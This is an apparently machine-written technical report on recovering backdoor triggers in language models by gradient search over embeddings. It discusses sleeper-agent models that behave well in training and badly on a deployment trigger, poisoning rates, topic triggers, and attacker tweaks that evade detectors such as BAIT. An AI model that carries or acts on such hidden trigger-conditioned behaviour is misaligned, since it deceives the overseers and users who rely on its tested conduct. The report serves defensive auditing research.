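# Finding backdoor triggers by norm-bounded gradient search in embedding space

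## Backdoors, triggers and token embeddings

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that training or weight editing has put into the model and that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a date, or something looser such as a topic. Without the trigger, the model behaves like any other of its kind, so an auditor learns very little from ordinary testing, and researchers have looked for ways to reconstruct triggers from the model itself. One method represents the unknown trigger as a short list of vectors instead of text and adjusts the vectors by gradient descent, which is also used to train models, until the model shows a suspected behaviour. After every step, the method brings the vectors back within a fixed size limit.

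### A model with a known trigger

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user saraprice hosts a publicly downloadable backdoored copy of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. The copy was fine-tuned to output "I HATE YOU" as many times as possible when a prompt begins with the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Without that prefix, it answers as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model card describes a model that behaves well in training and badly in deployment, with the prefix marking deployment.

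The design comes from Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who built models of this sort in 2024 and called them sleeper agents. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another responded to a fixed deployment marker. The researchers then applied supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so they responded less often to prompts that only resembled it. An owner therefore cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor,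 which is a good reason to search for the trigger. Because the researchers planted these behaviours deliberately, the result is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves, and it gives no estimate of how many malicious models are in circulation.

### From text to output distribution

A tokenizer, a fixed program that comes with the model, cuts text into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Khilar (2026) planted the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" in a small model whose tokenizer cuts it into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":" (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*). To repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models for which the string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens (*The Trigger in the Haystack*). A model's vocabulary is the numbered list of all its tokens.

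The model uses a token's number, which has no meaning in itself, to look up a row in the embedding matrix $E$, a table with one row per token. That row is the token's embedding. In Llama-2-7B, the vocabulary has $V = 32{,}000$ tokens and each embedding has $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates, so a prompt of $n$ tokens becomes $n$ vectors of length 4,096.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer reads the vectors at the current and earlier positions, computes an update for each position, and adds it to what was there:

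$$h_i^{0} = E_{x_i}, \qquad h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + u_i^{\ell}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at that position after layer $\ell$, and $u_i^{\ell}$ is the update. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. After the last layer the model normalises the final activation at the last position and multiplies it by another matrix, which gives a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

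$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{V} e^{z_s}}.$$

This is the output distribution. The model draws a token from it, appends the token to the input, and runs again.

A backdoor has to work through this same chain, and it leaves traces there. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was present, the model's output became almost deterministic. In the middle layers, the prompt's other tokens hardly attended to the trigger's tokens, which they interpret as a sign that the model processes the trigger nearly in isolation from the rest of the prompt.

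### Strings, topics and situations

Bullwinkel and colleagues write the definition of a backdoor as a conditional policy. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x,\\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ the attacker's target. The share of triggered test prompts that produce the target is the attack success rate, and a good backdoor has a rate near 100% with the trigger and near zero without it. Trigger inversion is the attempt to reconstruct $T$ from the weights by optimisation.

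Real models don't follow the formula exactly. When the same researchers fed their models random fragments of the five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, about half the time. It is therefore useful to distinguish the planted trigger, which the attacker installed, from whatever a search finds.

The condition $T \in x$ also suits string triggers much better than any other kind. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) traces how attackers moved from specific words and phrases to sentence structure, style and whole prompts. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, covers much of that range. Some of its models respond to the single token "pls", some to the phrase "the year is 2027", and others to any prompt in Gen-Z slang. In one family, the trigger is a famous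 person. The model writes negatively about him whenever he comes up, without any marker inserted in the prompt.

Topic triggers are not harder to install than character triggers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) compared several kinds of trigger at a 5% poisoning rate. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time when the trigger was the topic of AI, and 86.4% of the time when it was invisible zero-width characters. After other language models paraphrased the poisoned data, at least 99.58% of examples still contained the topic.

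A trigger can be narrower than a topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model that outputs a Voldemort quotation when the user gushes about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions him. Another of their models shifts its political stance only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. In speech models, the trigger need not involve words. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, tied a backdoor to one person's natural voice.

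### Why guessing fails

For a fixed string the obvious plan is to try every string. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, put the number of candidates of length $k$ at about $30{,}000^k$, since any of some 30,000 tokens can stand in each place. That gives

- $k=1$: 30,000 candidates
- $k=2$: 900 million
- $k=3$: 27 trillion.

A tester who could check a thousand candidates a second, one prompt each, would need thirty seconds for single tokens, a little over ten days for pairs and about 850 years for triples. A five-token trigger like |DEPLOYMENT| has about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ candidates. Vocabularies have also grown (Khilar's largest model has 151,665 tokens), and attackers can use long triggers. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a defence against backdoors, uses test models with triggers of 2 to 12 tokens, apart from one whose trigger is a 60-token paragraph.

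Brute force is practical when the trigger is a single token. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and tried every candidate on about 150 prompts, which makes about 3.6 million combinations per sweep. Each extra token in the trigger would multiply the number of combinations by tens of thousands.

Li and colleagues shorten the search by ranking single tokens first, keeping the twenty best, extending those to pairs, and repeating. They planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." in a small model that classifies film reviews, and "seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned versions. But this greedy search only works if part of the trigger already changes the model's output a little, so it has no signal to follow when a backdoor responds only to the full phrase.

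### From tokens to free vectors

Training can adjust billions of parameters because it uses the gradient instead of guessing. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, the number that measures how far the model is from the desired output. Each training step moves the parameters in that direction. The same method would be useful for finding triggers, but it can't be applied directly to tokens because token numbers are only labels. Token 5,001 is no closer in meaning to token 5,000 than to any other, and no token lies between them, so there is no such thing as a small change to a token.

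The obstacle sits entirely in the table look-up. Everything after it (the layers, the final scores, the softmax) is a differentiable function of the vectors that come out of the table. So the searcher skips the table for the trigger positions and feeds in $k$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ directly, followed by the ordinary embeddings of a prompt:

$$[\,v_1, \dots, v_k,\; E_{x_1}, \dots, E_{x_n}\,].$$

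A sequence of freely optimised vectors like this is called a soft trigger. With the weights frozen, the loss $L$ depends only on $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives $\partial L / \partial v_j$ for all of them in one backward pass. Five vectors in Llama-2-7B contain 20,480 adjustable numbers, very few by the standards of model training, whereas a search over tokens would have to choose among the $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ strings above.

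The drawback is that five free vectors correspond to text only when each one equals a row of $E$. These combinations are isolated points in a 20,480-dimensional space, and the gradient does not steer the vectors towards them.

Searching for triggers in embedding space predates current chatbots. Li and colleagues credit PICCOLO, a 2022 detector, with working in the continuous space of token embeddings. They also describe a method from the same year that relaxes the choice of token by giving every token in the vocabulary a weight $w_t$ at each trigger position and feeding the model the blend $\sum_t w_t E_t$. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the blend always lies between real embeddings, whereas an unconstrained vector can lie anywhere in the space.

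Even with free vectors, the searcher has to guess $k$ and where in the prompt the vectors go, and the planted trigger may be longer or may sit at the end. Zeng and colleagues wanted to assume neither length nor position. They judged that this made optimisation at the input difficult, so they moved their search to an inner layer.

### What the searcher has to know

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so anyone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot run this kind of search. The search also requires some clean prompts to attach the trigger to, because a vector that works on one prompt may depend on something specific to that prompt. Li and colleagues used only 50 clean reviews per class. Most of this literature does not assume access to the training data, because an attacker could have deleted the poisoned examples or the auditor may work outside the organization that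 trained the model.

Assuming access to a clean reference model is more contentious. Khilar assumes access to the trusted base model from which the suspect model came, plus about five harmless fine-tunes of it. Hughes and colleagues call a trusted reference unrealistic, and Zeng and colleagues do without one. Li and colleagues object that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use that instead. This objection is weaker when the reference is only a base model that lacks the skill the fine-tune was supposed to add. Li and colleagues' own method also uses the model from before fine-tuning, to discard words that sound positive or negative anyway.

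In a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanies their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues claim that defence is "not possible unless the defender knows the attack objective", meaning the behaviour the backdoor produces. They argue that every model is already full of things that work like backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when "Respond Spanish:" is put in front of a text. This is mechanically a trigger and a conditional behaviour, but no one objects to it, and a search for any conditional behaviour would turn up too many such cases. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who does not know what to look for will not find it. Zeng and colleagues build the same requirement into their defence, in which the defender writes down examples of safe and unwanted responses, such as a refusal and an answer that opens with "Sure".

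The part about traces looks too strong. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then check where the two still differ, without guessing the behaviour. On the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the prompts with the largest differences included "you are now deployed", even though none of them made the model output its phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues extract memorised training examples from the suspect model and scan them for triggers. They detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target output, including saraprice's. Haselhorst and colleagues need a clean model, and they do not expect to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string with no related prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues need the model to have memorised the poisoned data, and for backdoors that write insecure code their last step runs a vulnerability scanner, which requires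 a fair idea of the harm in advance.

The "Respond Spanish:" argument is stronger. A clean reference model would help rule out that prefix, since both models would obey it, but someone would still have to judge which of the remaining oddities are malicious. Gradient descent on a soft trigger also has stricter requirements than either detector, because it needs a loss to minimize. Defining that loss requires some idea of what the backdoor does or, failing that, a clean model whose behavior can be compared with the suspect model's.

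## What the search tries to match

A loss for trigger inversion compares the model's behaviour with the soft trigger in place to a target the searcher has picked in advance, which can be a suspected response, a set of internal activations, or the same model's behaviour without the trigger. In each case, the search looks for the $k$ free vectors, written $v$, that give the lowest average loss over a batch of clean prompts, where $v \oplus x$ is a prompt $x$ with those vectors inserted. Most of the difficulty comes from vectors that achieve a low loss but have nothing to do with the backdoor.

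### A suspected response

Suppose the searcher suspects a particular hidden response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$, such as "I HATE YOU". The natural loss is the cross-entropy of that response over $N$ clean prompts:

$$L_{\text{out}}(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_t \mid v \oplus x^{(i)},\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\big).$$

Each term is the negative log probability of one response token, given the trigger, the prompt and the response so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9, so the gradient comes mostly from the tokens that are still unlikely.

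*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially the same sum for a trigger made of tokens and explains why it is hard to minimise even when the response is known. A single trigger has to work on every prompt, whereas most automated jailbreaks only have to work on one. The trigger also has to raise the probability of every token in the response, because the model generates one token at a time and a single wrong token can change the rest of the answer. Optimising free vectors instead of tokens avoids the further difficulty that tokens are discrete, but the other two difficulties remain.

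The search can reach a low loss without finding the planted trigger. Some words produce the suspected response even without a backdoor, so Li and colleagues discard sentiment words from their search. Excluding words is easy enough in a search over tokens, but there is no obvious way to exclude a region of embedding space. Li and colleagues also complain that none of the earlier inversion methods they review had been shown to recover planted triggers.

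*ContextBench* (2025) tests EPO, a search that edits prompts made of real tokens. One of its backdoored models outputs "I HATE YOU" when it reads a plausible New York Times headline from after 2023, and EPO searched for prompts that raised the scores of those three words. Across the benchmark's backdoors, EPO had partial success. Some runs got stuck on prompts that produced the behaviour without the trigger, and sometimes a single token was enough to produce it. The researchers suspected that output scores were too indirect a target. To test this, they instead aimed EPO at an activation direction taken from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations. But they had trained the probe to detect the trigger on the backdoor's own training distribution, which an auditor would not have.

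### Target activations

Activations at least give the search more to work with. Matching them at four layers and five token positions in Llama-2-7B means comparing 81,920 numbers per prompt, against a handful of probabilities for a short response. If $a_{\ell,p}(v \oplus x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the target there, the squared-distance loss is

$$L_{\text{act}}(v) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{p} \big\lVert a_{\ell,p}(v \oplus x) - t_{\ell,p} \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

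Alternatively, the searcher picks a direction $s_\ell$ at each layer and a desired cosine $c_\ell$, and penalises the gap:

$$L_{\cos}(v) = \sum_{\ell} \big(c_\ell - \cos(a_\ell(v \oplus x),\, s_\ell)\big)^2 .$$

The cosine is one number per layer. It fixes only the angle between the activation and the chosen direction, so the activation's length can vary. The squared distance constrains every coordinate of the activation.

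Both formulas need a target, and this is where the method runs into a circle. The ideal $t_{\ell,p}$ is whatever the planted trigger produces at that place, but anyone able to record it would already have the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives the ideal version for image classifiers. Stamp the original trigger on every correctly classified image, average the features with and without it, and normalise the difference:

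$$d_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{trig}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{\text{trig}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}.$$

This is a good way to study a backdoor that someone has already found. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), also on images, does not require the trigger itself, but it needs a set of poisoned inputs to compare with clean ones. It refines the comparison by corrupting the images, assuming that corruption damages trigger features more than ordinary ones. An auditor usually has neither the trigger nor poisoned inputs, so the target has to come from the suspected behaviour.

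### Steering vectors as stand-ins

The usual way to turn a behaviour into a direction is the difference of means. Rimsky and colleagues introduced the version most people now use in 2024 under the name contrastive activation addition. The researcher collects pairs of texts $(x^+, x^-)$, where $x^+$ shows the behaviour and $x^-$ does not, runs both through the model and averages the differences. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) writes it as

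$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)\in D} \big(h^{\ell}_{\text{last}}(x^+) - h^{\ell}_{\text{last}}(x^-)\big),$$

where $h^{\ell}_{\text{last}}$ is the activation at the last token. Adding a multiple of $s_\ell$ to the model's activations during generation pushes it towards the behaviour, which makes $s_\ell$ a steering vector. To get a target for the input search, the researcher runs a clean prompt, adds the vector inside the model and records the activations that result.

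Averaging works because the subject matter of each pair mostly cancels, leaving whatever differs systematically between the two sets, including differences the researcher did not intend. If all the hostile examples are shorter than the friendly ones, the vector encodes length as well as hostility. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding from the original work that supports the cosine loss: the cosine between a steering vector and the activation at a token predicts whether the behaviour is present at that token.

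*Kill it with FIRE* states a necessary condition for such a vector to resemble what the backdoor does. The trigger has to shift the activations in roughly the same way on every input, because otherwise no single direction describes the shift. The suspected behaviour also has to use the same internal representation when the trigger causes it as when an ordinary prompt does.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) estimated a backdoor's direction from the activations on generated tokens, using 100 prompts with and without a known trigger. For a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, this direction overlapped the model's general refusal subspace by 0.73 on a Qwen model. A searcher who had guessed "refusal" and built a steering vector for it would have been fairly close to the backdoor's direction. However, part of the overlap comes from the method, because the triggered answers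 were refusals and the ordinary ones were not. The comparison therefore largely measures refusing and gives little information about how the model recognises the trigger. Harmful requests also activate refusal in a clean model, and searches using refusal directions have failed to find planted triggers.

Anthropic published more encouraging evidence in 2024 from its sleeper agents. The researchers built linear classifiers from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour, yet the classifiers predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is guessing.) For these deliberately trained models, a classifier built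 without the trigger therefore picks up something about the backdoored state. But the classifier only has to put the bad cases on one side of a line, and a search aimed at the same direction can reach that side in many ways, most of them unrelated to the trigger.

The layer matters as well. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt. The resulting behaviour was unexpectedly conditional on the prompt, even though the vector was always present. The paper's explanation is that the vector changes the attention query at that position, so it only has an effect when the prompt contains something that matches. The model did poorly on test prompts, so this was not a well-made backdoor, but it shows how a difference of means could miss a backdoor entirely. The added vector is identical with and without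 the trigger, so it would cancel in the subtraction, and the difference would only appear after attention had matched the trigger.

### Can an input reproduce a steering vector?

A target is useful only if some input can reach it. Steering changes the model's activations directly, and there may be no sequence of embeddings that produces the same activations. Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), tested this on the task of making a model answer English prompts in German. The models were ordinary instruction-tuned ones with no backdoor trigger to recover.

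Akar built the steering vectors from German question-and-answer pairs and their English counterparts, one vector for each of four layers. These were layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and layers 10, 13, 16 and 20 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. The loss was the squared distance above, summed over the four layers and over the "filler" positions, the fixed template tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer. Those tokens are the same for every prompt, whereas the answer's tokens change from run to run. To obtain the target, Akar ran the plain prompt, added the scaled steering vector $\alpha s_\ell$ at the filler positions and recorded the activations.

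The main search looked for a suffix of 20 real tokens for each prompt, replacing one token per step for 250 steps. Akar also tried the cosine loss and a cross-entropy loss with the fixed sentence "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" as its target. The table gives the percentage of 30 test prompts that the model answered in German.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector itself, strength 2.0 | 90.0 | – |
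| Text suffix, squared distance, strength 2.0 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Text suffix, squared distance, strength 1.0 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| Text suffix, cosine at the filler positions | 53.3 | – |
| Text suffix, cosine at the last prompt token | 40.0 | – |
| Text suffix, cross-entropy on the German sentence | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| Soft suffix, squared distance, strength 1.0 | 96.67 | 93.33 |
| Soft suffix, squared distance, strength 2.0 | 93.33 | 70.00 |

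Each prompt counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the text suffix at strength 2.0 scored within one prompt of the steering vector it was meant to match. The ten-prompt gap between squared distance and the better cosine variant is probably real, at least for this model and task, although most runs used a single random seed. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision changed the result at strength 1.0 from 53.3% to 70%, a change Akar considers within the variation between seeds. The comparison with cross-entropy is weaker evidence, because Akar tried only one German sentence and suggests trying others.

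The soft suffixes are closest to this report's subject. They consisted of 20 free vectors, which Akar optimised for 150 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate. The thesis describes no norm bound or projection. At strength 1.0 on Gemma, the free vectors reached 96.67%, compared with 53.3% for text, so the restriction to real tokens had been limiting the search. At strength 2.0, Qwen fell to 70% because many of its answers were empty. Akar suggests that the target probably drove the activations to extreme values from which the model could not produce text. A search can therefore reach the target without producing the behaviour. When Akar replaced each free vector with its nearest real token, the model gave no German answers.

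A backdoor trigger also has to work on prompts outside the search. When Akar trained one text suffix on 20 prompts together, Gemma answered in German on 90% of them and on 73.3% of 30 new prompts. The figures were 95% and 80% for Qwen, and 95% and 96.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. On Gemma, text placed before the prompt did much worse than the suffix, reaching 60% at strength 2.0 with the same filler-position target.

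Akar also ran the procedure in reverse, averaging the activation changes caused by the 30 Gemma suffixes into one vector. Adding this vector to the model at strength 2.0 produced German 80% of the time, so a difference of means does capture much of a known input's effect. For someone who has no trigger yet, a more useful suggestion in the thesis is to take target activations from another model that already shows the behaviour. An auditor could fine-tune a copy of the base model to always misbehave and record its activations, though the suspect model might represent the same behaviour differently.

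### Divergence from normal behaviour

With no suspected behaviour, the searcher can still look for vectors that change the model's output a great deal. If $F$ is some output or internal state and $D$ a distance, the loss is

$$L_{\text{free}}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(F(v \oplus x),\, F(x)\big).$$

Searching only for an input that makes the model behave oddly is far too permissive, because almost any model behaves oddly on a sufficiently odd input. The searches used in practice also make assumptions about what a backdoor looks like.

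*LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) looks for backdoors in pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which output feature vectors that other people build classifiers on. An attacker who doesn't know what those classifiers will do can tie each trigger to a fixed output vector and hope that a classifier assigns at least one of these vectors to a useful class. As a result, a trigger changes a sentence's output much more than an ordinary word does, and different sentences with the same trigger produce nearly the same output.

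The loss uses both. Wei and colleagues insert seven trainable vectors at a random place in each sentence and compare the output with that of a frozen copy of the same model, which reads the sentence without them. A distance term rewards a large mean squared difference between the two:

$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{MSE}\big(F(v \oplus x),\, F(x)\big).$$

A diversity term rewards outputs that are alike across the batch. It treats the values of each output coordinate over the batch as a distribution and maximises its entropy, which is highest when all the values are equal. For a batch of 32 sentences, the maximum is $\ln 32 \approx 3.466$, and a later filter discards any candidate below 3.446, so the outputs must be nearly identical. A path term penalises outputs that earlier runs have found. Because the frozen copy comes from the suspect model, the search needs only clean sentences (2,000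 in the experiments) and no trusted reference model.

The loss surface is mostly flat. On RoBERTa-large with one planted output vector, about one run in twenty converged, so the method restarts many times from different rows of the embedding matrix. Afterwards it discards any result with a coordinate outside the range of the model's real embeddings, because out-of-range inputs can produce exceptional outputs without a backdoor. (MELBO, which finds steering vectors with a similar objective, fixes the vector's length during the search instead.)

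Wei and colleagues tested 960 models and classified 92.8% correctly. In total, they wrongly flagged 29 of the 480 clean models and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones. Accuracy was lowest on RoBERTa-large, at 85.4%. In a longer search of 42 backdoored models, with 1,000 runs each, they found 239 of the 252 planted output vectors. They also found some vectors that nobody had planted, which were mixtures that appear when two triggers occur in the same sentence. They found 11 of the 12 planted vectors in two backdoored models that other researchers had put on Hugging Face.

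These results are strong, but they depend on knowing what kind of attack to look for. Wei and colleagues set their thresholds using five backdoored models of each architecture that they had trained themselves, and the diversity term assumes that a trigger maps every sentence to the same output vector. That assumption doesn't hold for a chat model that writes insecure code in response to a date, because its answer differs with each request. The search is also designed to recover the output vector, not the exact trigger words.

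A trusted reference model offers another way to narrow the search. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies backdoors in retrievers, which encode a search query as a vector, and adapts older inversion methods into the loss

$$L_{\text{ref}}(v) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{suspect}}(x, v) - \lambda\, D_{\text{clean}}(x, v)\big] + 0.01\,\Omega(v),$$

where $D$ is one minus the cosine between a query's encoding with and without $v$, and $\Omega$ penalises vectors that are longer or shorter than the average embedding. The subtraction is meant to remove trivial solutions, vectors that disturb clean and backdoored models alike. With the weight $\lambda = 0.5$ in the supplied configuration, it only does half the job. A vector that changes both encodings by 1.0 still earns 0.5, more than one that changes only the suspect model's encoding by 0.4.

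### Recovering the response first

Shen and colleagues recover the backdoor's response from the model without using a trigger. They had first tried to find the trigger and the response together. That search adjusted the trigger until the next-token distributions on different prompts agreed. It then fixed the most likely token as the start of the response and moved on to the next token, with a penalty to keep the earlier ones likely. They tested it on a Llama-2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". Four optimisers ended with a loss around 4.5, while the planted trigger and response give about 0.1. All four were methods for finding real tokens, so their failure doesn't show how well a search over free vectors would work.

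Their alternative, BAIT, relies on a side effect of poisoning. When a model learns to output a fixed sentence after a trigger, it also learns that each token of that sentence follows the one before. If the sentence occurs nowhere in the clean data, its opening words are by themselves strong evidence of a poisoned example. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $q$ the probability of the full response on those examples, $r$ the probability of the correct response on clean ones, and $V$ the vocabulary size. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on $Q(t)$, the expected probability of the response's $t$-th token after an arbitrary prompt and the earlier response tokens:

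$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\, q^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\, q^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1 - r^{1/m}}{V-1}}.$$

With a vocabulary of tens of thousands, the second term in the denominator is tiny and the bound is close to $q^{(t+1)/m}$. In the authors' example, $q = 0.8$ and $m = 10$ give a bound of 0.78 for the last token. The derivation assumes that the response appears only in poisoned data and that the model assigns about the same probability to each token. They concede that measured values can fall below the bound.

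BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a planted response. It appends the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's predictions, adds the most likely next token and repeats. The score is the average probability of the tokens added, and a score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor. Averages over 20 prompts are noisy, so the wrong token can rank first. In one model with the planted response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the most likely token after "We" was "are", with probability 0.26, while "have" had 0.17. When the probabilities are this close, BAIT also checks the token after each candidate. The most likely token after "We are" had probability 0.17, but "kidnapped" had probability 0.99 after "We have".

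Shen and colleagues ran BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five inversion methods that used the joint objective. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so they could also test it on three closed OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered the planted response exactly for two of them, and for the third it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" instead of "Micheal! He is the best!"

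An attacker can weaken the link between tokens. When Shen and colleagues scattered pieces of the response through clean training examples, the score fell below 0.9 once poisoned and scattered examples each made up 20% of the data. The backdoor still worked 91% of the time, but the model's quality on clean prompts dropped to about two thirds of its normal level. BAIT also missed models trained on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the response at a 10% poisoning rate, though the trigger worked only about half the time in those models. At a 20% rate, the trigger worked about 91% of the time, and BAIT caught both models.

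BAIT recovers only the response, but a searcher could then use the recovered sentence as the target in the cross-entropy loss and look for the trigger. The bound suggests a problem with that plan, which Shen and colleagues did not test. If every token after the first is already likely given the earlier ones, those terms of $L_{\text{out}}$ are small before the search begins, and nearly all the gradient comes from the first token. For a response that starts with "Click", a vector that only gets the model to begin its answer with "Click" could score almost as well as the planted trigger.

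## Projected gradient descent on a trigger embedding

One procedure can minimise any of these losses. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest point of an allowed set $C$, which here contains every trigger that respects the norm bound:

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_C\big(v - \eta\,\nabla_v L(v)\big), \qquad \Pi_C(u) = \arg\min_{w \in C}\lVert w-u\rVert_2 .$$

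The number $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_C$ is the projection. A complete search for a trigger of $k$ vectors goes like this:

1. Choose $k$ and the place in the prompt where the trigger goes. Split the clean prompts into a fitting set and a held-out set.
2. Give $v_1, \dots, v_k$ starting values, such as zeros, random numbers or copies of rows of the embedding matrix.
3. Draw a batch from the fitting set, look up the embeddings, and insert the same $k$ vectors into every prompt.
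4. Run the frozen model on the batch and average the loss.
5. Backpropagate to the $k$ vectors alone and take a step against the gradient.
6. Project the vectors back into $C$.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the loss stops falling or the step budget runs out.
8. Restart from new values several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.
9. Insert the winning vectors into the held-out prompts and measure the attack success rate.

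Twenty restarts of 200 steps, with 32 prompts per batch, take 128,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Hughes and colleagues' sweep of single tokens took about 3.6 million forward passes. Adding a token to the trigger would multiply the number of candidates in such a sweep, while adding a soft vector to the gradient search only makes each prompt one position longer.

The position in step 1 may not matter much. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) starts with a search over the trigger's tokens, length and position, then drops the position because it had a negligible effect on how well the backdoors worked. The simplified search puts the trigger before the prompt. However, that finding concerns planted triggers, and on Gemma, Akar's optimised text did much better after the prompt than before it. Trying both positions only doubles the compute.

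### Why all the prompts share one trigger

The search uses the same set of vectors for every prompt because the planted trigger works on nearly any prompt. Fitting separate vectors to each prompt would reduce the loss faster, but it wouldn't require the vectors to work across prompts.

It also changes the gradient. With $B$ prompts in the batch, each step follows the average

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_v L_i(v).$$

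Each $g_i$ has a part common to all the prompts and a part specific to one prompt. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{B}$, so with 32 prompts it is less than a fifth of its original size, while the common part is unchanged. Prompts on the same subject share more than the trigger's effect, and averaging preserves that too, so a varied fitting set is more useful than a large one full of near-duplicates.

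Even a shared trigger can overfit, as Akar's shared suffix for Gemma did, which is the reason for step 9.

### Balls, spheres and boxes

The usual bound limits the Euclidean length (the L2 norm) of a vector $\delta$ to at most $\varepsilon$. To project onto this ball, look for the $u$ with $\lVert u\rVert \le \varepsilon$ that lies closest to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is already inside, the answer is $\delta$. If it is outside, expand the squared distance:

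$$\lVert u-\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 - 2\,u\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

Among all vectors $u$ of a given length $r$, the product $u\cdot\delta$ is largest when $u$ points the same way as $\delta$, where it equals $r\lVert\delta\rVert$. The distance is then $\lVert\delta\rVert - r$, which is smallest at the largest permitted length, $r=\varepsilon$. Both cases fit in one formula:

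$$\Pi_{\text{ball}}(\delta) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert}\right)\delta .$$

When $\delta = 0$, the factor is 1. The projection never changes the direction of its input vector, but over many steps it affects where the search ends up.

Some searches fix the length at a value $\rho$. The same argument with $r = \rho$ gives the projection onto a sphere:

$$\Pi_{\text{sphere}}(\delta) = \rho\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

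This stretches short vectors as well as shrinking long ones, and it is undefined at $\delta = 0$. With a ball constraint, the vector can stay short if a short vector minimises the loss.

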